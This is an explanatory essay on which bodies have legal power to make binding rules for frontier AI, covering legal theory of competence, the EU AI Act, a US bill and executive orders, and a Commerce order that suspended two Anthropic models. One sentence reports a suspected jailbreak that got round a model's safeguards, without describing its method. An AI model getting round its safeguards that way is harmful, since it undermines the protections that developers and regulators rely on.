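# Who may make binding rules for frontier AI: the powers of legislatures, regulators, international bodies and private standard-setters

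## What it means to have the power to make binding rules

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a handful of companies build them. Legislatures, government departments, international organisations, technical standards bodies and the companies themselves have all written rules about how to develop, test and release these models. Only some of these rules are legally binding, meaning that developers have a legal duty to follow them. A developer has that duty only if the body that issued the rule had the legal power to issue it. A rule issued without that power is only advice, and the quality of a rule does not affect whether it is binding.

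Lawyers call the power to make binding rules competence. The term refers to legal authority rather than skill, so a minister may have the competence to regulate AI without knowing anything about it, and expertise alone usually does not confer it. Questions of competence arise both before and after a law passes. The European Union's AI Act is already in force, and questions remain about what the European Commission and other bodies may do under it. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the United States Congress, and part of the argument over it concerns which level of government should hold the power.

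### Creating a norm by declaring it

In *Directives and Norms*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1968) defined competence as the legally established ability to create legal norms by declaring them. By a norm he meant a directive that the members of a society generally follow and feel bound by. For example, when a minister signs a regulation on food imports, importers acquire new duties because the minister declared them. Ross compared such an act to a move in chess, since sliding a piece of wood across a board is a move only because the rules of chess make it one. Promises, wills, court judgments, licences and statutes work the same way.

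A norm of competence is a rule that grants the power to make binding rules and states the conditions for using it. Ross sorted these conditions into three groups.

Personal competence concerns who may act. In Ross's example, a Danish minister holds ministerial power because of a nomination under Article 14 of the Danish constitution. A regulation signed by the same person the day before the nomination would not be binding.

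Procedural competence concerns how that person must act. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the making of a will as his example in "The Variety of Laws", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The Wills Act 1837 requires two witnesses, and a document without them has no effect as a will, however clearly the writer expressed his wishes. Ross noted that the procedure for making rules that bind the public usually includes publication, so that the people bound by them can find out about them.

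Substantive competence (Ross wrote "substantial") concerns what the rule may cover. Hart cites an English statute of 1959 that let county courts try claims for the recovery of land with an annual value of up to £100. A judge had no power to decide a claim over land with an annual value of £101, even if the judge got the facts and the law right. Ross divided the scope of a power into the persons whom a rule may bind, the situations in which it may apply and the conduct it may require. An AI rule might require companies above a certain size (the persons) to publish a risk assessment (the conduct) when they release a new model (the situation). A regulator can exceed its power on any one of these three while staying within it on the other two.

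Ross treated all three groups as necessary. The legal theorist Gonzalo Villa Rosas (2017), in *Commanding and Defining. On Eugenio Bulygin's Theory of Legal Power-Conferring Rules*, argues that personal competence nevertheless comes first logically, because a procedure and a subject matter presuppose somebody who may follow the procedure and deal with the subject matter. In practice, if a statute gives a power to an office that nobody validly holds, there is no use in asking whether the office followed the right steps.

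### Exceeding a power and misusing it

Suppose an official acts outside the conditions. Lawyers say that the act is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", and for Ross it follows almost trivially that no norm comes into being. The conditions were conditions for creating a norm; the official did not meet them; so the official created nothing. (Courts complicate this. Hart observes that a judge's order made without jurisdiction still stands until a higher court quashes it.)

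Officials also have duties about how they use the powers they hold. For instance, they must act impartially and for the purposes of their office. Ross called such a rule a norm of conduct. Breaching it has a different result: the official's act remains valid, but the official becomes liable. In Ross's example, a business owner appoints an agent to sell goods and privately forbids sales below a certain price. The agent sells for less to a buyer who doesn't know about the instruction. The owner cannot use the instruction to escape the sale, since the buyer relied on the agent's apparent authority, but can sue the agent.

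Statutes do not always make clear which kind of limit they contain. In an example from Ross, a statute empowers the President of the Board of Trade, a British government minister, to regulate the import of some commodities after submitting the matter to the Minister for Agriculture. Suppose the President bans a certain cheese without submitting the matter, and a merchant then imports a cargo of it. If submission is a condition of competence, there is no ban and the merchant may sell the cheese. If it is a norm of conduct, the ban stands, the cargo is unlawful, and the President must answer for the omission.

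The words of the statute fit both readings, and Ross left the choice to the ordinary methods of legal interpretation. The purpose of the submission would help decide between the readings. If the legislature wanted farmers' interests heard before any ban took effect, a ban issued without that hearing defeats that purpose, and there is good reason to treat it as void. If the submission was only meant to keep a colleague informed, voiding the ban over a missed administrative step would harm everyone who relied on it.

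AI legislation raises the same difficulty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require this officer to make regulations by the procedure in section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code, under which an agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments. It would also require three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment. An Under Secretary who skipped the comments or missed the deadline would break the Act. The comment procedure looks like a condition of competence, because it governs how a regulation comes to exist. The deadline reads better as a norm of conduct, because it is hardly meant to leave the public less protected, as voiding a safety regulation issued on day 181 would do.

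### Binding oneself and binding others

Ross divided legal powers into two families. One, which he called private autonomy, belongs to every normal adult. It lets people bind themselves and dispose of their own rights, and several people can use it together to "legislate" for one another by contract. They are free to use it or not, and someone who sells a house passes the power to sell it on to the buyer.

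Public authority differs on each of these points. Only designated people hold it: ministers by nomination, members of parliament by election, the Danish king by inheritance. It lets them bind other people. They must exercise it, and must do so impartially and in the interest of the community. They cannot sell it or give it away; they can at most delegate its exercise while keeping the power themselves.

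An AI company exercises private autonomy when it promises a customer that it will test a model before release, and so do five companies that sign a joint agreement on testing. The agreement may bind all five, but it cannot impose a duty on a sixth company, even if many experts support the agreement. Only public authority can impose duties on a company that refuses to sign.

Law and a developer's own commitments can also work together. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The developer would choose much of the wording, as it might in a voluntary pledge. But the Under Secretary would set the minimum contents, and the duty to comply would come from Congress, so the developer could not escape that duty by withdrawing the document.

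Ross argued that a public authority's competence may rest on written rules made by a higher authority, whose own competence may rest on the written rules of a still higher one. Since the chain cannot go on for ever, it must end in a highest authority whose competence rests on no written law. Ross called the norm that establishes this highest competence the basic norm of the system, and he held that it exists as implied or customary law.

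Under the American bill, a regulation from the Under Secretary would rest on the FRONTIER Act, and the Act would rest on the powers that the Constitution gives to Congress. No further written law gives the Constitution its force. Americans, and above all American judges and officials, treat it as binding, and Ross's explanation stops at that settled practice. In the EU, a Commission measure under the AI Act rests on the Act, and the Act rests on the EU treaties, which the member states ratified under their own constitutions. A company that challenges a rule usually disputes only one of these steps. It may argue that the regulator went beyond the statute, or that the legislature had no power to pass the statute at all. The second argument is harder to win but does far more damage, because if the statute is invalid, the rules that rest on it are invalid too.

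### Commands, permissions or definitions

Legal theorists agree on most of these results but disagree about what sort of rule a norm of competence is. Some theories reduce it to a command. On Ross's version, the norm that empowers a regulator amounts to an order that everyone within its reach obey the rules that the regulator makes in the correct manner. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went further. As Hart reports his view, the only genuine laws are directions to officials to apply sanctions, and a rule about who may legislate merely states part of the conditions for applying them.

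Hart thought this distorted the facts. If the law requires two witnesses to a will, someone who uses only one has failed to make a will, but has committed no offence and disobeyed nobody. Some jurists replied that nullity, the failure of the act to take legal effect, is itself a mild sanction. Hart answered that if the punishment for assault were removed, the law would still set an intelligible standard, that people should not assault each other. If nullity were removed from the two-witness rule, no standard would remain, because a will without witnesses would be as good as any other. He also compared such rules to the scoring rules of a game, which do not exist to discourage players from missing the goal.

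The argument shows that nullity is not a penalty. It is weaker against Ross, because the implied command in his theory is addressed to the people subject to the power, not to the person who uses it. Ross also described norms of competence as constitutive, like the rules of games, so his view is closer to Hart's than the label "command theory" suggests.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright took norms of competence to be permissions. In Villa Rosas's account of his theory, they are higher-order norms that permit an authority to issue norms with a certain content. Against this, the logician David Makinson pointed out, in a passage Villa Rosas quotes, that someone who does something without permission has still done it, and may be punished, whereas someone who "issues" a passport without the power to do so has not issued one. The Argentine legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, who had earlier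 defended a permission theory with Carlos Alchourrón, came to reject it for a further reason. If a power were a permission, a prohibition on using it would contradict it, yet lawyers see no contradiction in saying that an official has a power and must not use it.

Bulygin concluded that norms of competence are definitions. They define what counts as a statute, a judge or a contract, and do not command anything. His view easily explains nullity, but Villa Rosas reports two objections to it. Bulygin left unclear whether these norms define the legislator, the act of legislating or the product, and a definition alone does not seem to explain why anyone should obey the rules a competent body makes. Villa Rosas answers that the same norm works as a definition for an observer who wants to identify a legal practice and as a requirement for a participant who wants to achieve something within it.

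The dispute has limited practical importance for a regulated company. Ross, Hart and Bulygin would all say that a regulation made outside the regulator's power creates no duty, and that a developer need not show that the regulator behaved badly. Only the permission theory implies that the rule is valid and the official is to blame, which is a good reason to doubt that theory. The distinction between having a power and being allowed to use it is still useful in drafting statutes. A legislature that wants to restrain a regulator can withhold part of the power, in which case a rule that exceeds the power granted is void and companies need not comply. Or it can grant the whole power and forbid certain uses, in which case a rule that breaches the prohibition binds companies and the official faces the consequences. If a statute says only that the regulator "shall not" do something, a court has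 to guess which of these the legislature intended.

### Four meanings of "authority"

Arguments about who has the authority to govern AI often conflate four things. The one described so far is legal power, or competence.

Expertise does not by itself give anyone the power to make binding rules. The FRONTIER Act provides for panels of experts to advise the Under Secretary on licensing private safety assessors. A panel may understand the risks far better than the Under Secretary does, but its opinion would still be advice, because the bill gives the licensing decision to the Under Secretary.

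The ability to compel also differs from the power to make binding rules. A chip supplier with no power to make law might still force an AI company to change its plans by threatening to withhold deliveries. Ross gave the extreme example of a robber who orders bank employees to hand over the money. They may well obey, but Ross saw no point in saying that a norm now exists for them. Legal power can also exist without much force behind it. Ross counted international law as law, although no world body has a monopoly of force to uphold it.

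Legitimacy, finally, is a justified claim to be obeyed, and philosophers disagree about what could justify one. Competence does not guarantee legitimacy, because a parliament may follow the correct procedure and still pass an oppressive statute. The statute is lawful, but whether people ought to obey it is open to argument. Legitimacy also differs from acceptance, which is a fact about people's attitudes. Ross thought that stable legislation depended on acceptance. In his view, citizens who lose a vote normally treat the decision as their own up to a point, beyond which they obey only out of fear, if at all.

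### The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is an EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as the screening of job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models and applies to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes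 that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetical steps of a computer). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main duties for high-risk uses do not yet apply.

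The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is narrower in subject and focuses on catastrophe, which broadly means a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill as introduced covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its duties grow with the developer's size. Every covered developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. A "very large" developer, with revenues above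 $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess the developer's safety measures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time under a final order. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order.

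The bill is not yet law, so it binds no one. It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that it was referred to two House committees the same day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The main change concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The July text would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's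 outline of 19 November would displace weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which reported at the end of the month that the full text was not yet public. The current Congress ends in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Unless Congress passes the bill in the weeks before then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

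## Who may issue the rules: legislatures, presidents and appointed officials

A legislature can usually show its personal competence by pointing to the constitution. Article I of the US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Under the EU treaties, the European Parliament and the Council make EU law, normally on a proposal from the European Commission. Britain has no single written constitution, and its Parliament's power rests on custom of the kind that Ross put at the top of every legal system.

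Every other body needs a grant of authority from the constitution or a statute, and the grant must be to the office that issues the rules. If Congress authorizes the Secretary of Commerce to license exports, the Secretary of Energy cannot use that authority, even if the two agree on policy.

In 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill, so the US President and his officials acted on frontier AI with powers they already had, or believed they had. Some of their measures bound federal agencies, others were not binding, and one ordered a developer to withdraw two models from foreign users.

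### What a president can order

The leading case on presidential orders is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a national strike, and President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorised this. Truman relied on his general powers as chief executive and commander-in-chief, and lost by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Under the Constitution, the president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, which Black took to mean that the president is not a lawmaker.

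Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power varies with what Congress has done. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. If Congress has been silent, he has only his own powers and is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress is in the weakest position. Jackson thought Truman was in that position, because Congress had already passed statutes on the seizure of private property and none of them fitted what he had done.

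A president has much stronger legal authority within the executive branch. The Constitution gives him the executive power, and officials who disregard his lawful instructions can lose their jobs. He can therefore give an agency binding instructions without a new statute, as long as he does not tell it to break the law or to use a power it lacks.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, stays within these limits and places its duties on agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue directives on the cyber defence of civilian government systems. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Several departments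 had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could show such models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

Developers may stay out of this framework, which the order describes as voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Section 5(c) prevents developers and members of the public from enforcing the agencies' duties in court, but an agency that missed its deadline would have to answer to the President.

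Trump would have needed more legal authority than the order cites to make the review compulsory. The order begins with the usual appeal to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no statute that would let him review models before release. Without one, a compulsory review would have fallen at best into Jackson's zone of twilight, and a general duty on private companies looks a lot like the lawmaking that Black denied to presidents. The government could reply that models capable of serious cyberattacks are a matter of national defence, where presidents have more power of their own. This argument has some force, but the Supreme Court rejected Truman's even though he had a war and a threatened steel shortage to support it.

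The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines "covered" models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

In a simpler example, Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents such as letters, websites and reports. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the order imposes no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but a post does not create a legal duty either.

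The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. The FRONTIER Act uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which only Congress can change. If Congress passed both the Act and a new definition, the new definition could change which models the Act covers.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

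On the day he signed that order, Trump also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

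The Accord does not bind agencies or developers as law. The companies signed as private parties, and a president's signature cannot turn their promises into a statute. According to Arnold & Porter, the text calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the four measures, but this is a recommendation for companies that did not sign. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to put the measures into law "over time", which would be unnecessary if the Accord were already law.

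A company that signs and then ignores the Accord may still face legal action. Arnold & Porter mention lawsuits over deceptive business practices and, for publicly traded companies, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over misleading statements to investors. Customers may write the commitments into contracts, and a court might treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In each case the duty comes from consumer law, securities law, contract or negligence, and the Accord only helps to show that the company breached that duty.

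Signatories could face liability for doing what they promised in the Accord. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), another law firm's note, warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to "pace" development. A presidential signature neither requires such cooperation nor exempts it from antitrust law, but a statute could do either.

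On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring list four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

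Coordinating and reporting require no power over developers, and a president cannot create rule-making power by announcing a committee. The members keep the powers of their own offices, but those powers do not pass to the Force. For example, Ferguson cannot give it the FTC's rule-making power, which belongs to the commission, not its chairman. The Force's report could still lead to binding rules if the President told agencies to act on it using their existing powers, or if Congress enacted its proposals.

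### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June the government moved from coordination to a direct order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company believed the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but thought the weaknesses the jailbreak exposed were minor.

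The order came from the Commerce Department, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the letter himself. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The Department can send one without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. It had used such letters before to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

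The doubts about the order concern whether it fell within the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Department's regulations, not whether Lutnick had the authority to issue such orders as an official. He held a Senate-confirmed office, and the Act is the Department's main authority for controlling exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compared it with the two provisions Commerce cited. One, a regulation, covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to all foreign nationals, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence use the models served. The other provision, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

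Another question was whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used its models. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In 2016 the Department explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

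The government could have answered that remote access may give away some of what the weights contain, because a competitor can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a technique known as distillation. According to the essay, however, the regulations exclude a program's machine-readable code from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) suggested another basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might fit that definition. The letter, however, restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

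Judging by the published arguments, the order was strongest against foreign employees with direct access to the weights and weakest against ordinary users. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

The dispute matters because, under Jackson's test, Lutnick's power depends on whether the 2018 Act covers the order. If it does, he acted with Congress's authorisation and had the strongest kind of executive power. If it does not, he had no power of his own to issue the order, and the President would have to claim a constitutional power to make a company withdraw a product in a field where Congress has already legislated. Lutnick's legal position would then be close to Sawyer's in 1952.

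A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June. A week later Commerce dropped the licence requirement, and access began to return on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The FRONTIER Act would impose some similar duties by statute. Here the government used a disputed order as leverage to bargain with one company, and other developers acquired no duties.

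### Who appoints the Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would expressly grant authority to the executive branch, but the July text has a problem with who receives it. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate "officers of the United States" and the Senate to approve them. Congress may make an exception for "inferior officers" and let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint them. It may not make an exception for the others, whom lawyers call principal officers.

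A single line in the definitions of the U.S. House bill, as introduced, provides that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Under Secretary would make the regulations, license the private assessors and decide whether to raise the thresholds that determine which companies the Act covers. Someone with that much power is plainly an officer of the United States, so the appointment would be valid only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

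The title "under secretary" does not determine whether an official is a principal or an inferior officer. The other under secretaries of Commerce need Senate confirmation, but Congress can require confirmation for inferior officers too. In Edmond v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court defined inferior officers as those whose work is directed and supervised at some level by people who took office with the Senate's consent. Two later cases show how the Court applies this test.

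United States v. Arthrex (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce appointed. They could cancel a patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their final decisions, since the statute let only their own board grant a rehearing. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that inferior officers could not have this much unreviewable power. It kept the judges' posts but allowed the patent office's Senate-confirmed director to review their decisions.

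The Court reached the opposite result in Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025), which concerned a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services health insurers must cover without charge. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appointed the panel's members, and a statute described them as independent. The challengers argued that this independence made them principal officers, who needed Senate approval and had never received it. The Court held, six to three, that they were inferior officers because the Secretary could dismiss them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect.

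A company challenging the Under Secretary's regulations would rely on Arthrex. The bill lets the Under Secretary issue them without the Secretary's approval. It does give the Secretary the power to suspend dangerous models in an emergency, which suggests that its drafters deliberately left the Secretary out of rulemaking. If the Under Secretary has final authority over rules for the whole industry, no Senate-confirmed official is supervising the most important part of the Under Secretary's job.

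The government would rely on Braidwood. The Under Secretary has no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that courts have long held that the power to appoint an official includes the power to dismiss that official, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Secretary could therefore dismiss an Under Secretary who refused to change a regulation. The comment period would also give the Secretary time to intervene before a rule became final. Above all, the bill is silent about review by a superior, whereas the patent statute in Arthrex barred it.

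The government's reading seems better, but the bill does not expressly let the Secretary block a regulation, so a court would have to find that power in the Secretary's general authority over the Department. The Court did something similar in Braidwood, but Congress would be unwise to rest the whole Act on the Court doing so again.

Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words. A House Science Committee (2026) text for another bill, H.R. 9363, assigns a task to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" an under secretary, so the power belongs to the Secretary and the under secretary exercises it on the Secretary's behalf. Congress could also require Senate confirmation, but a slow confirmation could use up much of the 180 days allowed for the main regulations.

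### Who can dismiss a regulator

For decades Congress limited the President's power to dismiss the heads of agencies such as the FTC, which makes and enforces binding rules on business conduct. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities.

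Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that case the Supreme Court had allowed the restriction because it saw the FTC's work as mainly "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, that officials who use it are his assistants, and that he cannot be responsible for assistants he cannot dismiss. The Court considered making rules with the force of law and enforcing them against companies to be clearly executive work.

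Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the central bank should be treated differently. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

Slaughter changed who controls the people who make the FTC's rules, but left the agency's power to make rules in place. If Congress created a commission to write binding rules for frontier AI, it probably could not stop the President from dismissing members whose rules he disliked. Congress could still require Senate approval of the members, a quorum, or a supermajority vote before the commission acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that such requirements might limit one party's control but make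 the commission slower to act.

The decision does not settle the Under Secretary's position. The Court did not decide whether the President may personally dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. Even if the President could dismiss the Under Secretary, that would not show that the Under Secretary is an inferior officer, since the President can also dismiss cabinet secretaries, who are principal officers. Under Arthrex and Braidwood, inferior status depends on whether a Senate-confirmed superior, such as the Secretary, supervises the officer's work.

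### The European Commission and its AI Office

The EU avoided this appointment problem by giving the power to an institution, the European Commission. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust these tasks to its AI Office. The Commission set up the Office in January 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and the Office has no legal personality of its own.

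The AI Office's staff can evaluate a model, question its provider and prepare a case. But a decision to fine the provider is legally the Commission's, and the provider must sue the Commission to contest it. The European Parliament votes on the commissioners as a body before they take office, but it has no vote on the head of the AI Office, a civil servant who uses the Commission's powers. This arrangement is close to the "acting through" wording in the American committee text.

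The commissioners must also take their decisions together, although they can authorise one member or a senior official to adopt routine measures. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision fining plastics manufacturers because the commissioners had not properly authenticated the text they adopted. An AI Office notice to withdraw a model would likewise bind the developer only if the Commission had taken the decision or validly authorised somebody to take it.

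### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute has considerable influence but no power to make rules. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models that developers agree to show it. Anthropic said in June that the institute was among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If the institute had found a serious flaw, it could have warned the company or advised ministers, but no statute would have let it order the company to withhold the model.

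The government needs an Act of Parliament, or powers granted by one, to impose new duties on companies, because English courts have held since the Case of Proclamations in 1610 that the Crown cannot create new offences by proclamation. Parliament could give such powers to a minister or to the institute. Until it does, a developer that refuses a test may damage its relations with the government but breaks no law.

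Under China's Legislation Law, several government bodies can make binding rules for AI companies. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the central government) makes administrative regulations, and ministries and certain other central agencies make departmental rules within their remits. A departmental rule must implement a law or a measure of the State Council. Without such a basis, a ministry may not add to people's duties or reduce their rights.

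China's best-known AI rules are departmental rules of this kind. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry, science and public security, jointly issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The bodies cited existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the legal basis. The Legislation Law allows departments to issue joint rules on a subject that falls under several of them, so each body could use powers it already had.

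The Cyberspace Administration is unusual in this group because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission, but its power over companies also rests on written law. The State Council authorised it in 2014 to regulate internet content, and later statutes gave it further responsibilities. Since a 2023 revision, the Legislation Law has also allowed "institutions provided for by law" to issue departmental rules, a phrase wide enough to cover bodies outside the ordinary list of ministries. A Chinese AI company that wanted to dispute the Administration's authority would therefore have to challenge particular rules rather than its general power to make them.

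## How much power a legislature can hand to a regulator

Even an official who validly holds an office has only the rule-making power that the constitution or the legislature gives that office. Legislatures usually set the main policy in a statute and delegate to another body the power to make binding rules within that policy. American and European courts both allow this delegation, but they enforce its limits in different ways.

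### Why legislatures delegate

Congress needs a majority in both chambers, and normally the President's signature, to change a number in a federal statute, but an agency can change a number in its own regulation without either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that agencies can write more rules, in more detail, than Congress has time for. They can also hire specialists in a narrow field, while a congressional office must cover everything from farming to defence.

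The paper cites US export controls on supercomputers as a warning. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The power to update the limit had helped for a while, but officials needed a different measure.

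Delegation also has drawbacks for the legislature. Voters cannot remove the officials who write regulations, as they can the legislators who pass statutes. Regulations are easier to challenge in court than statutes, and a later administration can repeal them without Congress. Since Trump v. Slaughter, Congress must also expect the President to control how an agency uses any power Congress gives it.

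### The intelligible principle

The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not hand its legislative power to anyone else, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. Congress may still give an agency discretion in carrying out a statute, as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The phrase comes from a 1928 case on customs duties.

In FCC v. Consumers' Research, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied this test to a charge on telecommunications companies. A 1996 statute requires the companies to pay into a fund that subsidises services for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not fix the amount, so each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates a rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 per cent.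 Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a cap for it.

The Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the statute set out the general policy that the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power, and found that it set out both. The FCC had to collect a "sufficient" amount, which she read as barring it from collecting either less or more than the programmes need. It could subsidise only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. Congress had described these services as "evolving" and told the FCC to update them as technology advanced. Kagan accepted this because the same conditions applied to every update. A statute on frontier AI could likewise fix the criteria and let the regulator update the list of what they cover.

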